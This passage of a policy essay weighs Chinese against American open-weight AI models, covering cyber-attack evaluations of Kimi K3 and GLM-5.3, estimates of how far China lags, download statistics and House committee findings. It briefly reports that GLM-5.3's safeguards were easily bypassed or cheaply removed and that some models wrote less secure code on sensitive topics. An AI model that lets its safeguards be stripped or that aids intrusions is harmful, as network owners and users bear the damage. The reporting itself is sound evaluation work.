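Since then the tests have concentrated on finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and its weights eleven days later. Between those dates, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint test of the model (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

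The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected networks more than to well-defended ones. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

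Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that on 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledged that it also helps defenders.

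The security firm Irregular was less alarmed about the model's capabilities. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

### How many months behind China is

*DeepSeek Unmasked* quoted a lag of three months. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 came out roughly four months apart, which is a similar gap, but this compares only two models. Later estimates use many tests, and most of them are longer.

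UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, made a similar estimate for GLM-5.3. The CAISI figures for GLM-5.2 below are the time between its release and the release of the American model CAISI considered similar.

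| Source | Chinese model | What the tests covered | Lag behind closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subject areas | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
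| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models on short tasks than on long attacks, where a model has to plan and keep going for many steps. UK AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to plan.

Small differences in score can also move an estimate by months. GLM-5.2 and V4 score within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they share, but CAISI puts one about six months behind and the other about eight. That difference is weak evidence about whether China caught up between April and June.

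A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability, since a Chinese model can be only a few months behind fast-improving American models and still be unable to do what the newest ones can. In April 2026, two closed American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI estimates that GLM-5.2 matches models from before those jumps, and warns that this lag doesn't predict how soon open models will make similar ones.

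The benchmarks also don't show how Chinese developers got this close. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on distillation. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies called the campaigns "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" and thought the Chinese government probably knew about them, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

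The list includes the developers of V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so some of the ability CAISI measured may have come from American models. If a lot of it did, blocking distillation would lengthen the lag. But the advisory is about the outputs of closed models, so it is not evidence that American open weights helped.

Hawks take the short lag to mean that China is close enough for any American help to matter, and that defenders have only months to fix their software before similar hacking abilities become free to download. Supporters of open release reply that if a Chinese laboratory will publish an equally good model within months, withholding an American one gains little time and leaves users with the Chinese one. The supporters have the better case for any American model weaker than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

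## The case that America needs open models of its own

Many businesses and researchers want a model they can run on their own servers and train on their own data. An American company that keeps its weights private can't offer them that. If the good open models are Chinese, these users will choose them. Their products will then depend on developers who answer to Beijing, and will inherit any bias or security flaws in the weights. People who make this argument conclude that withholding American weights cedes the market to China. They worry mainly about Chinese weights reaching users in America and elsewhere, whereas the hawks who objected to Llama worried about American weights reaching China.

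### Why different people want American open models

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made the case in August 2025, when he launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). His essay in Interconnects, *Towards American Truly Open Models*, is mostly about research. Academics can't take apart or retrain a closed model, so they work on open ones. The most exciting work in mid-2025 was on reinforcement learning using problems whose answers a computer can check, and researchers did most of it on Alibaba's Qwen models. Lambert fears that the next big ideas will come from China, because Chinese laboratories share their methods and American ones increasingly don't. He wants American developers to publish training data and code along with the weights, which is more than DeepSeek released with R1.

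The Trump administration cared more about influence abroad. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models have geostrategic value because they could become worldwide standards in parts of business and academic research. The administration wanted those standards to reflect American values. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to each developer, but proposed to support open models, partly by making computing power easier for startups and academics to get.

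Analysts in Washington have added other reasons. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) warns that America bet on frontier models and may be losing ground to a cheaper open alternative. Hedlin (2026) wants open models to be safer, and argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the government should make safer open models a national priority.

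*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, calls for a safe harbor for open weights, meaning a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. That would help if fear of lawsuits keeps American companies from publishing their models' weights, but it wouldn't pay for training a model.

Lambert estimated that catching up would take at least one American laboratory, and preferably several, working on open models with 10,000 or more leading AI chips each. He wanted results within six to 12 months. He did not estimate the total cost in dollars, but called the often quoted $5 million for DeepSeek's V3 misleading. Ten thousand chips is about a sixth of the roughly 60,000 that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had access to, though many of DeepSeek's were weaker.

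### What the download figures measure

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed public figures on who uses open models. It tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and sorted them by where the developer is headquartered. Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million.

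Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models made by training an existing one further. The Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

A download in these figures is any request to Hugging Face for a model's files. Automated software tests may fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy. Some users get their models from other sites. The regional totals are based on where a model was made, not who downloaded it, so they can't show how much American business relies on Chinese models. Derivatives are better evidence that somebody worked with a model, but a derivative needs only six downloads to count, so many may be experiments that nobody uses.

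Most of the Chinese lead comes from one company:

| Model family | Developer | Downloads by March 2026 | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 942 million | November 2023 |
| Llama | Meta (US) | 476 million | November 2023 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | 79 million | July 2025 |
| Nemotron | Nvidia (US) | 31 million | August 2025 |
| Olmo | Allen Institute for AI (US) | 15 million | August 2025 |
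| Granite | IBM (US) | 9 million | August 2025 |

Without Qwen, Chinese models would have had about 208 million downloads, less than a third of the American total. Qwen is strongest in small models. Models with under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

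American models can still find users. To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand calculate a relative adoption metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads model *m* had *t* days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest count at the same age among leading models in the same size class, *b*. A score of 1 means a model has as many downloads as the tenth-place model had at that age. The larger gpt-oss model, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored about 20 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored about 11 after 60 days, while DeepSeek's V3.2 stayed below 1. The gpt-oss score is somewhat inflated because its size class has few strong competitors. The next most downloaded model in that class is a French one from 2024.

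These scores support the claim that people will use American open models if good ones exist. They don't support the idea that America lost the market because of its own restrictions, since no American law stopped anyone from publishing. American companies lost users mainly because they published weaker models or none at all. Meta's models had 37% of the traffic among the leading open models on OpenRouter in January 2025, but had dropped out of the top ten by August. Llama 4, released in April, was not as good as the best Chinese models, and Qwen had simpler licenses than Llama.

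### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told Congress

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint investigation of three American companies that use Chinese models.

Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

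DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that one of these models, embedded in a larger system, could take six months to replace, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

The committees' five findings, with supporting figures from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), are:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models had 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the previous year.
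2. Companies choose them for cost, customization and near-frontier performance, and America has no competitive open alternative. The best American open model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. American firms also sell Chinese laboratories training data, worth about $500 million a year according to a Forbes report the committees cite.
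4. Beijing promotes open weights deliberately, with state money, to make other countries dependent. Some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.
5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

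The two chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, compare this to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecom equipment makers. A House committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it.

The comparison with cell-tower equipment is apt when it comes to tracing. Chinese weights can be harder to find than a radio on a tower, because people adapt and rename models, as Anysphere did. The comparison is weaker when it comes to replacement, since DoorDash could drop most of its Chinese models almost at once. Airbnb and DoorDash had also paid the Chinese developers nothing, and the committees accept that running the models in America greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

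Beijing could keep future Chinese models from foreigners, though it can't switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for security and control in the same July 2026 speech. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance these aims. If China stopped releasing open models, American users would keep the ones they had but gradually fall behind until they switched.

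### What the chairmen now recommend

The first of the committees' five groups of recommendations is called "Build the American Alternative". The chairmen want a national open-weight initiative. They asked President Trump to give companies that develop open-weight models access to federal computing resources, and to direct agencies to use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

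They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). An "AI bill of materials" would show buyers which models a product contains.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China wanted tighter export controls and preparations for strategic surprise. It had already proposed keeping Chinese models out of government, but Moolenaar's call for Washington to help American companies publish weights is new. In another committee letter, *The US Must Win the AI Race*, he called weights the "most sensitive—and weaponizable—component of AI systems" and wanted all frontier models trained in the United States. He can hold both views if the American open models stay below the frontier.

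His tone toward the companies also changed during the investigation. When it opened in April 2026, the chairmen accused Airbnb and Anysphere of building on "Chinese Communist AI models" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). By July they were writing to DoorDash that they recognized companies' reasons for choosing such models, including lower costs and greater customization (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

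### A stalled bill and talk of restrictions

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, has a bill with similar aims, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152). It would have the Commerce Department identify what keeps people from adopting American open models and work with companies to fix it. The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries and publish a comparison of those models with American open models on cost, performance and adoption.

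A House subcommittee approved H.R. 10152 on 1 September 2026 and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). None of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Like Hawley's bill, H.R. 10152 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Evans's summary of the bill mentions no money or chips for training models, which Lambert thinks America lacks.

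After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the administration considered discouraging the use of Chinese models through procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had looked at putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. That would be a poor way to stop Americans from using their models, because the list covers only exports. Z.ai is on the list, and Americans can still download its GLM-5.3 model.

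By November the Treasury Department and the White House science office were discussing a milder rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support, and that the government had not yet restricted Chinese AI companies. Airbnb responded that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". A federal government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

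A disclosure rule would at least address the tracking problem. A ban would force companies to choose between American closed models, which often cost more, and American open ones, which may be worse. Price matters a great deal because most corporate AI work is routine. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said cheaper models can do many such tasks for up to 50 times less. Some customers may care only about price and would accept a cheap closed model. But Airbnb and Anysphere, which retrained the Chinese models they use, needed weights or something close to them.

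American developers have begun to offer more open models. In July 2026, Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model designed for customization. Meta has Muse Glimmer, Reflection AI has Beam, and Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family, partly because it expects customizable models to increase its chip sales.

### What if China downloads them too?

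Alibaba can download an American open model as easily as Airbnb can. Hawks can also argue that an American model would have to be better than the Chinese ones to win users back, so the release that gained America the most market share would also offer Chinese laboratories the most. Supporters of open models have three answers.

One answer is that China already has comparable models. The chairmen's report contains some evidence of this. In July 2026 a tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Two years earlier, Chinese military researchers had been adapting Llama. But a tender shows only what the military wants to buy, and the military may prefer domestic suppliers for reasons other than quality. A Chinese laboratory could still learn from an American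 model that the Chinese military would never use. The answer would also no longer hold once an American open model was clearly better than the Chinese ones.

Another option is to release only models below the frontier. Since Chinese models trail the best closed American ones by roughly four to eight months on most tests, an American company could publish a model that beats the Chinese ones and still keep its best model private. A Chinese laboratory would gain a few months at most, and even less from small models, which make up most downloads. A better American rival to Qwen's small models could win many users without showing Alibaba how to build a frontier system. There is less room for this approach with large models, and there would be none if China caught up.

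The last option is to test a model before publishing it. Such tests have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. According to the joint House report, people could cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400, and an American open model's safeguards might be just as easy to remove. The chairmen also point to recent attacks on South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An equally capable American open model could have powered it too. American alternatives would reduce dependence on China and exposure to its censorship, but they wouldn't make open models harder to misuse. A safety test also wouldn't show how much a model would help a Chinese competitor, since a model that is useless for hacking could still save Alibaba months of work.

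Better evidence could settle part of this dispute. If Chinese laboratories gain a lot from American open weights, some of their new models should turn out to descend from gpt-oss or Nemotron. Outsiders can sometimes detect a model's origins, as a developer did with Composer 2, although distillation is harder to spot. If Chinese laboratories keep building on their own base models, the hawks' reply is much weaker.

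The case for American releases also depends on whether they take users from Chinese models, and the evidence so far is mixed. The larger gpt-oss model became by far the most downloaded in its size class, but China's overall lead grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million in the seven months to March 2026. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese. A few good American models haven't reversed the trend, though nobody knows how much larger China's lead would be without them.

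Dependence on Chinese models is less dangerous if companies can switch quickly. Congress has detailed answers from only three companies, and DoorDash's suggests that switching is usually easy. If that is typical, China's market share gives Beijing little leverage over American companies today, and Washington has time to build an alternative before imposing any restrictions.
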